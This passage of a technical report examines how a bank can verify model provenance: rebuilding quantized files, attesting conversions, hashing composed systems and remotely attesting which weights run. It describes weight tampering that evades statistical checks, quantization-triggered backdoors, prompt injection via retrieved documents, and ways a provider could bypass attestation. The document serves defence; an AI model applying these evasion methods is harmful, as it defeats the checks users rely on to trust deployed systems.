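They also tried to regenerate one model's calibration data from the same text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the regenerated data changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. B therefore has to publish the calibration file it used and include the file's digest in its statement.

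Three of the 4-bit files matched on x86 when rebuilt with the recipe in their own headers, so a patient outsider could rebuild at least some popular models. Nobody has measured what share. Four repositories from one cooperative publisher are too few to estimate it, but they are enough to show that the obstacle for recent files is mostly documentation.

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of the source digest, recipe, calibration file, environment and accompanying files such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log, which the bank could check without quantizing anything itself. One honest rebuilder who gets a different digest is enough to expose a dishonest quantizer. The proposal depends on willing rebuilders, and Liu and Tsai do not name any. A large customer such as the bank could reasonably rebuild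 the few models it uses.

### Why approximate checks fall short

If the exact environment is unknown, the bank might accept a rebuilt file that is close to B's. Liu and Tsai measured how well this would work on a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without tampering, differences between environments changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations each. Changing a code by one step typically moved a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about twenty times as far. Counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations should therefore separate tampering from rounding.

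When both environments were known, the count reliably detected crude tampering (random one-step changes) affecting as few as 0.02% of the weights. A verifier who doesn't know the environment has to tolerate the differences between every plausible pair, which raises the threshold to about 0.2%. An attacker could change about two million weights in this model and stay below that threshold.

Careful tampering needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was below the 0.1 threshold, and none of their three statistical tests detected the tampering. The attack was modest and worked on only two of three prompts, but it shows that closeness to the original weights doesn't guarantee that a model is free of tampering. Sharif's draft has the same weakness, since verifiers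 are meant to reject a quantized model if the error in any layer is unusually large. The error figures also come from the quantizer's own signed record, so verifiers have to recalculate them before relying on them.

Checking an exact match on a random sample of the file is another possible shortcut. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks and the bank rebuilds k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

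P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N, and the approximation holds for small samples. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of the kind GGUF uses. If 100 are bad, rebuilding 810,000 gives a 95% chance of detection. That is only 3% of the file, but if a single block is bad, the bank has to rebuild 95% of them for the same chance. It also has to confirm that the matching pieces of the source are genuine, and if A signed one digest for the whole file, this means downloading all of it. Sampling saves little work in the cases where an attacker has been careful.

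### Attesting the conversion instead

B could avoid all this by quantizing inside a trusted execution environment and publishing the hardware's signed record of which program ran on which input. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that works this way. The system hashes everything that enters and leaves a step, runs the step inside a protected area on an Intel processor, and signs the record with a key generated there. Each record includes the digest of the records for its inputs, so the records form a lineage in which the hardware, as well as the supplier, attests to every link.

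In preliminary tests, Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, BERT and a model for ranking search results, and reported that training took less than 8% longer. They did not test quantization. They list poor support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle, but this should matter less to B, because llama.cpp quantizes on a CPU.

Liu and Tsai would use attestation only where re-derivation is impossible. They point out that it requires the bank to assume that the hardware isolates the program, that nobody can forge its record, and that the approved quantizing program is sound. The last assumption favours neither method, since rebuilders would run the same program and reproduce any fault in it. The hardware assumptions are a real disadvantage, because re-derivation needs no special hardware.

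Anyone with the inputs can attempt a re-derivation years later, but B has to produce the hardware record during the conversion, so attestation cannot cover files already on the hub. However, attestation still works when the output varies from run to run or when B cannot show the inputs to outsiders. The reply to Liu and Tsai is therefore a good one for new conversions, provided the bank trusts the hardware maker.

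### Which changes can be repeated exactly

GGUF quantization is a favourable case for tracing because it produces the same bytes every time on one machine with one build of the software. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 configurations ten times and saw no variation. For one model, they also repeated the earlier conversion from the developer's original files to a full-precision GGUF file and got an exact match. They did not test methods that quantize on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, and they expect that some of these will need attestation.

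A merge should be fairly easy to reproduce when it is a simple weighted average. Each new weight depends on just two old ones, as in 0.3 × w₁ + 0.7 × w₂, so there is no search for a best scale and no long sum. But compilers may fuse the multiplication and addition, which can change the rounding, so the person merging would have to record the compiler's contraction setting along with the proportions and the digests of both parents.

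Fine-tuning is much harder to trace. Training computes an error and adjusts the weights thousands of times. Each step involves enormous sums, which GPUs split into parts and add in whatever order is fastest. The order affects the result because of rounding. A machine that keeps two digits computes (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 10, because it rounds 10.4 down both times, but it computes 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 11. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a small discrepancy carries forward into every later step.

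*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of machine. Many training programs offer a deterministic mode, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. Determinism helps the developer repeat a run, but an outside auditor with different hardware needs reproducibility.

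An earlier scheme, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), had the trainer store its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different GPU could follow them. This controlled the differences between GPUs, but it slowed training and required a lot of storage. Everyone involved also had to trust the auditor, and the owner of a closed model would have to give the auditor its weights.

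Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn went further in September 2026 with Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum across all hardware and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. They also replaced ordinary random numbers with ones computed from a seed and a position. An auditor can replay any single training step on a consumer GPU, a PC processor or an Apple computer and compare the result with the published digest for that step. These changes made training about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software on the 48 GPUs they used.

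No single auditor could replay the whole run on a home computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to replay a few steps each. Training on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) at 4.7 million a step takes about 85,000 steps. Their guarantee that the model "was trained exactly as declared" holds only once somebody has checked every step. If volunteers have checked a random 90% of the steps, a single dishonest step has a one in ten chance of having gone unchecked. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic.

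Two months later, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, greatly reduced the cost for one number format. Instead of fixing the order of each sum, they make the order irrelevant. The format, MXFP4, stores numbers in about four bits each, and every product of two such numbers is a whole number times a power of two. Write the whole numbers being added as a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and so on. If

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴

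then every partial total is small enough for the GPU to hold exactly. No rounding occurs, and any order gives the same answer. Their software checks this condition cheaply while the model trains and recomputes the doubtful sums by a slower exact method. On one collection of educational web text, 99.2% of the results of the main matrix calculations met the 24-bit limit.

Rhyner and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and the final weights were identical. With the manufacturers' ordinary software, the two runs differed from the first step. With larger inputs, the exact version of the program took 12% to 61% longer per step than an inexact version. The experiment started from a model that someone else had trained, so it resembles fine-tuning, but it was short and used at most four GPUs at a time.

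These results suggest that C could make its adapter training repeatable with acceptable overhead if it accepted the restrictions on number format and software. The data is probably the larger obstacle, because the bank could only repeat the training if C handed over its examples of fraud, which may come from other customers. Attesting the training run would let C keep these examples private, so attestation is the more practical of the two methods for fine-tuning on confidential data.

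### Malicious source weights

Re-derivation checks B's file against A's weights but does not check A's weights themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until somebody quantizes them into GGUF. B could quantize such weights honestly, make a true statement about the conversion and have every rebuilder get the same digest, yet the resulting model would be dangerous. Attesting the conversion would not help either, because the right program did run on the stated input. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get a working attack, so the code may take some skill to use.

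Sharif's draft lists this threat among those it addresses, but its limits on quantization error are unlikely to catch it, since an honest conversion produces errors of ordinary size. Tests of the full-precision model would miss it too. The bank therefore has to run its own tests on the quantized file it will use. It can't rely on A's published test results for the original, even if a rebuilder has confirmed that B's copy is faithful.

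## Giving a composed system one identity

The bank tested its compliance assistant before approving it and wants to know whether the system now in production is the one it tested. Valid signatures on the files are not enough to show this. An engineer setting up the production copy could swap the adapters of the analyst and the coordinating agent. All the files would be present, with valid signatures and lineage records in order, but nobody would have tested this arrangement. More generally, Spoczynski and Melara say that current attestation systems cannot cover a live composition of models, adapters and prompt templates while also letting a verifier check each part efficiently.

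The bank needs a system identity, which is a digest computed over the parts, the role of each part and the connections between them. Two deployments are the same system if their identities match. The parts should include the software that runs the model and its settings, because the same weights can give different answers under different low-level code. The digest should exclude the machine's serial number and the customer's question, or no two deployments would match. A system identity specifies which system the bank means, but it doesn't show that this system is the one running.

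### Inventories and names

Many organisations already keep something similar, a software bill of materials (SBOM). *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's components. It names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP, as two of the leading formats, and finds that neither captures the full complexity of AI systems. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a minimum list of contents for AIBOMs in May 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives their purpose as transparency and traceability.

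An inventory helps the bank find out whether it uses a component with a newly discovered flaw. Two inventories of the same system often differ, since each can carry its own timestamp and serial number, but that matters little for this purpose. The contents may also be second-hand. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a generator that takes the name of a Hugging Face model and fills in the inventory from the public model card, licence and configuration. The study then checked that each file was well formed, but this check doesn't show whether the model card was accurate.

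The difference depends partly on how strictly the format is used, though. According to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), the current version of CycloneDX can describe services, dependencies and machine learning models as well as files. A bank that specified which fields to fill in, required a digest for every part and left out the timestamps could use a hash of the result as a system identity.

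Names and accounts are further from what the bank needs. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed registry for AI agents, gives each agent a random 96-bit identifier unrelated to the agent's contents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) ties each agent's identifier to a private key, so only someone with the key can sign as that agent. This shows who signed a message, but the operator can replace the model behind the key and keep signing. *AI Identity* (2026) comes closer by separating a model's identity, which can be a digest of its weights, from an agent's identity, which also depends on its prompt, persona and permitted tools.

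| Change | Account or key | Plain list of parts | System identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the analyst's adapter | Same | Different | Different |
| Swap the two agents' adapters | Same | Same | Different |
| Start an exact copy under a new account | Different | Same | Same |

### Hashing the parts into a tree

The Merkle tree that Sigstore uses for its log can also summarise a system, with the parts as leaves. To keep the numbers small, replace SHA-256 with a toy rule for combining two digests, H(x, y) = x² + 3y mod 101. Anyone could cheat this rule, but it shows the steps. Take four of the bank's parts, with these digests:

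- B's quantized model: 12
- the coordinator's adapter: 30
- the analyst's adapter: 41
- the tool server: 58

The software combines the first pair, H(12, 30) = 32, and the second pair, H(41, 58) = 37. It then combines the results to get the root, H(32, 37) = 24, which the bank signs.

Suppose C's auditor wants proof that the analyst's adapter belongs to the approved system, but the bank doesn't want to reveal its full list of parts. The bank sends two numbers, 58 and 32. The auditor hashes the adapter to get 41, computes H(41, 58) = 37 and H(32, 37) = 24, and compares 24 with the signed root.

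If D releases a new tool server with digest 66, the software computes H(41, 66) = 61 and H(32, 61) = 96, reusing the earlier value 32. A system with 1,000 parts would need about ten such steps. This saves the bank little computation, because nearly all of it goes into hashing the model file, and an ordinary manifest also lets the software skip unchanged files. A tree is worth the added complexity when the bank wants to prove that one part belongs to the system without revealing the others, or when a server holds thousands of adapters.

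*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) discusses two alternatives to the tree. One is a cryptographic accumulator, which compresses a set into one number and gives each member a proof of fixed size. The RSA version represents each part by a prime number, say 3, 5 and 7. With the modulus 3233 from the signature example and a starting value of 2, the accumulated value is 2^(3×5×7) mod 3233 = 2917. The proof for the second part omits its prime, 5, and is 2^(3×7) mod 3233 = 2168. A verifier raises 2168 to the fifth power modulo 3233 and gets 2917. The order of the parts doesn't matter because their primes are multiplied together. But adding a part invalidates every existing proof, and anyone who knows the prime factors of the modulus can forge proofs, so users have to trust whoever generated the modulus.

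An aggregate signature, such as a BLS one, combines the signatures of A, B, C and D into one short signature. The verifier still needs the digests and the public keys to establish who signed which file. However, C's signature on an adapter is valid whichever agent loads it.

Sun and Evans also propose combining all three methods by putting the root of a tree into an accumulator and signing the result. They describe this as compact and based on several mathematical assumptions at once. But the root is already one short digest, so the accumulator doesn't make it any shorter. Anyone who could construct two systems with the same root would also get past the accumulator and the signature.

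### The required properties and the bank's system

Sun and Evans of Dell want to attest parts separately and combine the results into a proof for the whole system. They state six properties and give formulas for five. The property without a formula, which they call dynamic attestation, is that verification stays valid when parts change during operation, without attesting the whole system again. Let S be a set of parts, A(S) the proof computed from it, V a check that returns 1 if a proof is valid for a set, and ⊕ an operation that combines two proofs.

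- Composability: A(S₁ ∪ S₂) = A(S₁) ⊕ A(S₂). The proof for two sets together follows from their separate proofs.
- Order independence: A(S) is the same in whatever order the software processes the parts.
- Transitivity: if S′ contains S and V(A(S′), S′) = 1, then V(A(S), S) = 1.
- Determinism: computing A(S) twice for an unchanged system gives the same result.
- Inclusion: A(S ∪ {C}) = A(S) ⊕ A({C}), so adding one part does not mean starting again.

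The main construction is a Merkle tree. The software sorts the leaves by digest before pairing them, so their original order doesn't affect the root. If a level has an odd number of nodes, the software pairs the last one with itself.

This tree cannot detect the engineer's mistake. With the adapters swapped, the sorted digests are still 12, 30, 41 and 58, and the root is still 24. Without sorting, the leaves would be 12, 41, 30 and 58, and the root would be 74, which exposes the swap. But then two engineers who list the same system's parts in different orders would get different roots. Sorting prevents this, but it also removes each part's original position, which was the only record of its role. The formula that Sun and Evans give for a language model has the same problem. It is a union of proofs for the environment, the hardware, the model and the software libraries, and it doesn't record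 which group a digest came from.

Adding a second copy of a part can also leave the root unchanged. Without the tool server, the leaves are 12, 30 and 41. The software pairs 41 with itself, H(41, 41) = 87, and the root is H(32, 87) = 73. If a second analyst with the same adapter is added, the leaves are 12, 30, 41 and 41, and the root is again 73. If the bank's rules require a second analyst to check the first one's work, the root would not show that the second was missing.

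Bitcoin had this flaw. The Bitcoin Development Mailinglist's *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012) explains that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] gave the same root. Sorting makes the trick harder, because the copied part must have the largest digest, but someone who controls a prompt could add spaces to it until its digest comes last. If S is a set, as Sun and Evans define it, it cannot contain the same thing twice, so the second copy is dropped before hashing and the root still does not depend on the number of analysts.

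The sorted tree isn't composable either. For example, one set might contain the model and the analyst's adapter, with root H(12, 41) = 65, and another the coordinator's adapter and the tool server, with root H(30, 58) = 64. The software computes the combined set's root, 24, from H(12, 30) and H(41, 58), and neither pair occurs in the two smaller trees. With a real hash function, nobody can work back from a root to its leaves, so there is no practical way to compute the combined root unless somebody supplies the leaf digests again.

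The equation for inclusion is a special case and fails for the same reason. If the bank adds a tool with digest 20, the sorted leaves become 12, 20, 30, 41 and 58. The first two pairs are now 12 with 20 and 30 with 41, so the software can reuse none of the old combined values. With an accumulator, anyone can add a part by raising the old value to the new part's prime, but merging two finished accumulators still requires the parts of one of them. Aggregate signatures can be merged directly if the two sets have no part in common, but the bank's two agents share the quantized model, so they don't meet this condition.

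Transitivity, as Sun and Evans state it, guarantees almost nothing, because a proof computed correctly from S is valid for S whether or not a larger system exists. The bank would want the stronger guarantee of a short proof that the new system still contains everything in the old one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines such a proof for public logs of web certificates. It works because the log adds new entries only at the end, whereas a sorted tree may insert them anywhere.

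Determinism is the easiest property to satisfy, as long as everyone encodes the same information as the same bytes. It should apply to the identity and not to a machine's signed evidence, which has to change each time to show it is fresh.

### Hashing roles, counts and connections

The repair is to hash a description of the system instead of a bare set of digests. Each leaf becomes a line that states a role, a type and a digest, and further lines state the connections:

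- coordinator, model, 12
- coordinator, adapter, 30
- analyst 1, model, 12
- analyst 1, adapter, 41
- tool server, program, 58
- coordinator sends jobs to analyst 1
- analyst 1 calls tool server

The prompts, the chat template and the settings get their own lines. The software sorts the lines by their text, which is now safe because each digest stays attached to its role. Swapping the adapters changes the second and fourth lines, and therefore the root. A second analyst adds lines that begin "analyst 2", so the hash also covers the number of analysts. Rewiring the coordinator to call the tool server directly changes the connections but not the files.

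The tree also needs two changes, both of which Laurie and colleagues make in theirs. When the number of leaves is odd, their tree carries the last one up without copying it. In the toy example, three leaves then give H(32, 41) = 36, while the four leaves 12, 30, 41 and 41 still give 73. They also put one marker byte in front of each leaf before hashing it, and a different one in front of each pair. The tree in *Composable Attestation* has no markers, so an attacker could create a file consisting of two digests placed end to end. Its digest would equal that of the pair, and a system with two such files would have the same root as the real system with four parts.

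The repaired identity is deterministic and independent of the order of processing, and it allows proofs for single lines. It still does not satisfy the composability equation, but nesting can be used instead of composing identities. If the assistant becomes part of a larger fraud department system, the larger description can contain the line "compliance assistant, system" followed by the assistant's root. An auditor can then check the larger system without inspecting the smaller one. However, two engineers who group the same parts differently will get different roots. They also have to agree on names, since calling the analyst a "reviewer" changes the identity even if nothing else changes. A company can impose such conventions on its own staff, but suppliers would need a shared standard.

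*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines something close to this for a single agent. Its Agent Identity Document lists the model, the tools and the method for verifying each of them, and the document's digest is the agent's ID. Because the method is included, a verifier knows what proof to ask for, but replacing a witnessing service's key gives an unchanged agent a new ID. The paper's sample document identifies its model, GPT-4o behind a web address, by name and version because outsiders cannot hash the weights. The ID would stay the same if the provider changed the weights without changing the name. The definition covers one model with its tools, so the bank would need another document to describe how its two agents connect.

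### Parts that change while the system runs

A fixed description works for the bank's assistant only if the assistant doesn't change. Many agents load an adapter for one request and drop it for the next, search a document store, or find new tools on a network. An identity that covered all of this would change with every request, so nobody could approve it in advance, but if it covered too little, an approved system could become a different system and keep the same identity.

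*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its context. Tool definitions and user messages both reach the model as text, and nothing inside the model separates them. The surrounding software can separate them, because tools determine which actions are possible, while messages, memories and preferences influence which action the agent picks. Zhou's agent certificate therefore contains a digest over each tool's name, version, code and permissions. If an agent certified to write and test code gains a web browser, the digest no longer matches and the certificate stops working until someone authorises the change.

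For a closed-source tool, Zhou hashes only the public description, which consists of the tool's name, version and request format. This hash would have changed when the Postmark server moved to version 1.0.16, which added a line of code that copied customers' emails to the developer. If the developer had added that line without changing the version number, the hash would have stayed the same.

*ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) identifies a robot controlled by a language model by hashing the names of its capabilities but not their versions. The robot can replace version 1.0.0 of its "grasp" program with version 1.1.0 and keep its identity, along with the safety certificate tied to it. In 100 simulated updates of a robot arm, the identity never changed, while a variant that also hashed the versions went through three identities per update. This result follows from the choice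 of what to hash, an objection that Qin and colleagues discuss. They also warn that a later version may behave quite differently under the same identity, so other checks have to catch a dangerous update.

They argue for accepting this because a fleet of a million vehicles that each update once a week would produce a million identity changes a week, each of which would have to reach certifiers, insurers and regulators. That figure looks inflated if the vehicles run the same software, because an identity computed from the software alone would be the same for all of them, and the certifier would have one new value to approve. Records do need continuity, but an account name can provide it. The bank can keep one name for its assistant for years and attach a new system identity to it after each update. An identity made by hashing component names without versions would not have revealed the change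 to Postmark's 1.0.16.

Zhou's line is better for the bank, though context can do as much damage as a new tool. A retrieved document may contain instructions that the model follows, and Zhou cites recorded attacks of this kind that succeeded in every undefended trial. Memory can cause the same problem more slowly. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) describes an agent that turns its log of events into general lessons. Both the log and the lessons are kept outside the agent's identity, so its identity is the same after two years of lessons as on its first day.

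As a practical test, an item belongs in the identity if the bank would want to approve a change to it before the change takes effect. Otherwise it is an input. The identity should include the rule that governs the input, and the system records the input itself with each request.

| Item | In the identity | In the record of each request |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter chosen per request | Digests of all permitted adapters and the rule for choosing | Digest of the adapter used |
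| Retrieved documents | The search program and the sources it may read | Digests of the documents returned |
| Newly discovered tools | The permitted tools, or the rule for admitting others | The tool's digest, the call and the result |
| Memory | The program that writes and reads it | Digest of the memory at that moment |

Skills are a harder case. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) describes them as bundles of instructions, code and tool declarations that an agent loads while it runs. A skill arrives like an input but becomes a new part of the system, so by this test the bank should list permitted skills by digest. The paper also proposes giving each component its own fingerprint, with similar components getting similar fingerprints. This could help a reviewer see whether an update changed the instructions or the code, but certifying that a component is unchanged still requires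 an exact digest.

Rules for admitting new parts can be too broad. If the bank's description permits any tool that D has signed, D can release a new tool every day without changing the system's identity, and the bank has in effect approved all of them in advance. If the description instead lists exact digests, the bank has to review each new release, an inconvenience it should accept for a tool that can send email.

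## Attesting which model is running

A system identity identifies the system the bank approved, and valid signatures show that the files reached E unaltered, but neither shows what E's machine loads. The machine might run a smaller, cheaper model while the approved one stays on the disk, and every check of the disk would pass. Querying the machine doesn't help, because E controls the software that responds and can make it return the approved digest whatever model is loaded.

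The answer has to come from a component that E cannot reprogram, usually a part of the processor with its own signing key. In remote attestation, such a component sends signed evidence about a machine's state so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to rely on that machine.

### The roles and the two routes for evidence

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the usual vocabulary. The IETF published the document, also known as RFC 9334, as information for engineers and not as a formal standard. It defines these roles:

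- The attester produces evidence about itself, meaning signed measurements and other claims. In the bank's case this is the virtual machine on E's hardware that runs the model.
- The verifier appraises the evidence. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements it expects if the approved software is running.
- The relying party acts on the result. Here it is the bank's application, which decides whether to send a customer's transactions.
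- The endorser vouches for the attester's ability to produce honest evidence. This is normally the chip maker, which puts a signing key in each chip and certifies it.

An endorser is necessary because nothing measures the lowest layer of a machine. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "root of trust" for a component that the verifier must accept on an endorser's word. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it.

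*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a longer guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses "attestation" more broadly to include technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Its product list includes both AI governance software from FairNow and IBM and protected processors from Intel and AMD. A supplier that offers the bank "attestation" may therefore mean a document about a model, with no evidence about the machine that runs it.

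In attestation as the IETF defines it, evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a result back, much as an employer checks an applicant's history. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties.

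A passport saves work when many customers use the same machine. It also keeps the raw evidence hidden from them, which matters if the evidence contains sensitive details. But it describes the machine only as it was when the verifier checked it. A background check can use fresh evidence every time, but the verifier has to be reachable for each check. The bank can avoid relying on an outside verifier by running one on its own computers.

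### One exchange, step by step

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a cloud provider runs many of them on one physical machine. The program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never gets. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to serving AI models this way, assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the disks, the network and the hypervisor.

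The evidence begins with a measured boot. A machine starts in stages, and each stage takes the digest of the next one before handing over control. The digests go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value, digest of the next stage)

The toy rule from the system-identity example, H(x, y) = x² + 3y mod 101, can show how the register reveals an altered kernel (the core of the operating system). The register starts at 0, and the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up settings have the digests 7, 20 and 15, so the register goes to 21, then 97, then 61. If E installs an altered kernel with digest 22, the register goes to 21, then 2, then 49. The firmware measures the altered kernel before it runs, so the kernel cannot keep its own digest out of the register. Once running, it can extend the register further, but with a real hash function it has no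 practical way to bring the value back to 61.

The bank's software can then question the machine:

1. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The bank's software sends a nonce, a random value that it has not used before.
3. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report that contains the register values, the nonce and a digest of the public key.
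4. The hardware's attestation key signs the report. On Intel machines the processor first adds a code that only the same processor can check. A separate protected program checks that code and then signs, so the hypervisor cannot alter the report on its way between them.
5. The bank's software checks the signature by following a chain of certificates up to the chip maker's own, which it already holds.
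6. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, that debugging is off and that the register holds the reference value, 61.
7. It encrypts the customer's transactions with the attested public key and sends them.

The nonce stops E from replaying an old report, made when the machine still ran the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor a protected program that runs in debug mode, so debugging has to be off even when the right program is running on genuine hardware.

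Because the signed report covers the public key, only the attested machine can decrypt what the bank sends. Without the key, the exchange would show only that an approved machine exists somewhere. E could pass the bank's nonce to that machine, return the genuine report, and receive the transactions on an ordinary server.

Many services instead decrypt requests at the provider's front-end server and forward them to the machine running the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the provider can then read the data, so encrypting it again on the way into the protected area adds no protection. This also weakens the evidence about the model, since the provider could attest one machine and forward the bank's requests to another.

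The comparison in step 6 is only useful if the bank knows which software produces 61. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let every party read the protected program's source code. They would also make the build reproducible, so that each party can rebuild the program and check that whoever built it added nothing that isn't in the source. If an exact rebuild is impossible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, which is presumably slower and less conclusive.

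### Weights that load after the boot

Basic attestation measures the machine's state at launch, and the server loads the weights from disk later, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from protected machines. In the example, the register reached 61 before the machine had read any of the model's weights.

Engineers often keep the weights out of the boot image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many models and so rarely has to change. But the boot measurement is then the same for all of those models. If B's quantized model has digest 12 and E loads a cheaper model with digest 13, the register holds 61 in both cases. In the recommended design, the owner of secret weights can have the decryption key released only to an attested machine, which assures the owner about where the weights go. But the bank, as a user, learns only that an approved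 loader is running, not which model it loaded.

To close this gap, code that the boot has already measured must also measure the weights. The loader could hash the weights once they are in protected memory and extend the register with the result. The register would go from 61 to H(61, 12) = 20 for B's model and to H(61, 13) = 23 for the cheaper one. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built a prototype of this kind with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU (*PAL*M*, 2026). Trusted code in the virtual machine hashes the model, the data and the outputs of a task, and puts the result in a report field that software is allowed to fill.

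Tinfoil instead fixes the expected weights before boot. Its tool divides the model's files into 4 KB blocks, builds a Merkle tree over them and writes the root into a configuration file. A digest of that file goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the boot process measures. When the model server reads the disk, Linux's dm-verity checks each block against the root and returns an error if the block doesn't match. In the toy example, choosing a different model would change the digest of the start-up settings from 15, so the register would no longer reach 61.

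The kernel checks the data on every read, which leaves no gap between checking the data and loading it. Tinfoil prefers this method to ordinary signature checks for that reason.

A machine that measures and reports will run the cheaper model, and the bank finds out from the evidence, whereas Tinfoil's machine will not load it. Both methods depend on the earlier boot measurements, since a malicious loader could report 12 while loading 13. The bank therefore has to check the software's measurements as well as the digest of the weights.

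| What E does | Does the boot measurement alone reveal it? | Does adding a digest of the model's folder reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Loads other weights with the approved loader | No | Yes |
| Edits the chat template in the model's folder | No | Yes |
| Loads an adapter from elsewhere, where the approved software allows it | No | No |

The last case matters for the bank because its two agents share B's model and differ only in their adapters and prompts. The trusted code has to measure the adapter and prompt files too, or measure the whole system description.

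### What two commercial services attest

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, a service that runs models on machines set aside for one customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reported the launch of an encrypted version in September 2026. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the service uses both of the IETF's routes. On Intel machines, it uses passports. Intel's attestation service appraises the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends a nonce and appraises the evidence itself, using NVIDIA's service only to check the GPU.

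Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what the evidence covers.

| Component | AMD machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Intel machines |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Azure's firmware, which runs the machine's virtual security chip | Virtual firmware, its configuration and the TDX module |
| Kernel and start-up | Boot chain, kernel, initial file system, partition table and command line | Kernel, initial file system, boot parameters and operating system components |
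| Operating system files | Root hash of the read-only file system | Root hash of the read-only file system |
| Model-serving software | The policy that limits which packaged programs may run, and the machine's configuration | The same policy, and measurements taken while the machine runs, for example of the serving software |
| GPU | Firmware and driver measurements, secure boot and debug status | The same |
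| Model weights | No separate digest listed | No separate digest listed |

The evidence might still cover the weights indirectly, if Cohere packs them into one of the approved programs, but Cohere's list does not mention this. The omission is consistent with Cohere's aim of keeping prompts secret from itself and the cloud provider, because only software could copy prompts elsewhere, and the evidence covers the software. But the listed measurements are not enough for the bank to verify that the model answering is the one it tested.

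Cohere's *Security Model* somewhat overstates its case when it names Cohere among the parties the customer does not have to trust. Cohere supplies the program that runs the checks on the customer's side and publishes the reference values, so a careful customer has to examine both. Cohere describes the software inside the vault as open source and reproducible, which would allow this, but according to Kerner, opening the full serving software was still a plan at launch. Some firmware from the hardware makers and the cloud provider is closed, and physical attacks on the hardware remain a risk.

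The Model Vault app also shows a green shield next to each attested model. Cohere warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing connects it to the customer's session. Instead, the program on the customer's side protects the data by not sending it if a check fails.

Tinfoil's evidence covers the model's weights. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the digest of the configuration file. The configuration file specifies the program images and the root hash of the model's files. The machine also checks its GPUs during boot and stops if they fail the check. For an open model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, compute its root hash and compare it with the one in the configuration file. For a private model, an outside customer can confirm only that the root hash hasn't changed.

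In Tinfoil's shared service, a customer's software normally verifies a router, which also runs in a protected machine, and the router verifies the machine that serves the model. The router looks up the latest release that Tinfoil has published for that model and accepts machines that match it. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights, and the router would start sending requests to machines running it. The change would appear in a public log, but the bank would notice only if it compared the new root hash with that of the model it had tested.

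### The cost in speed

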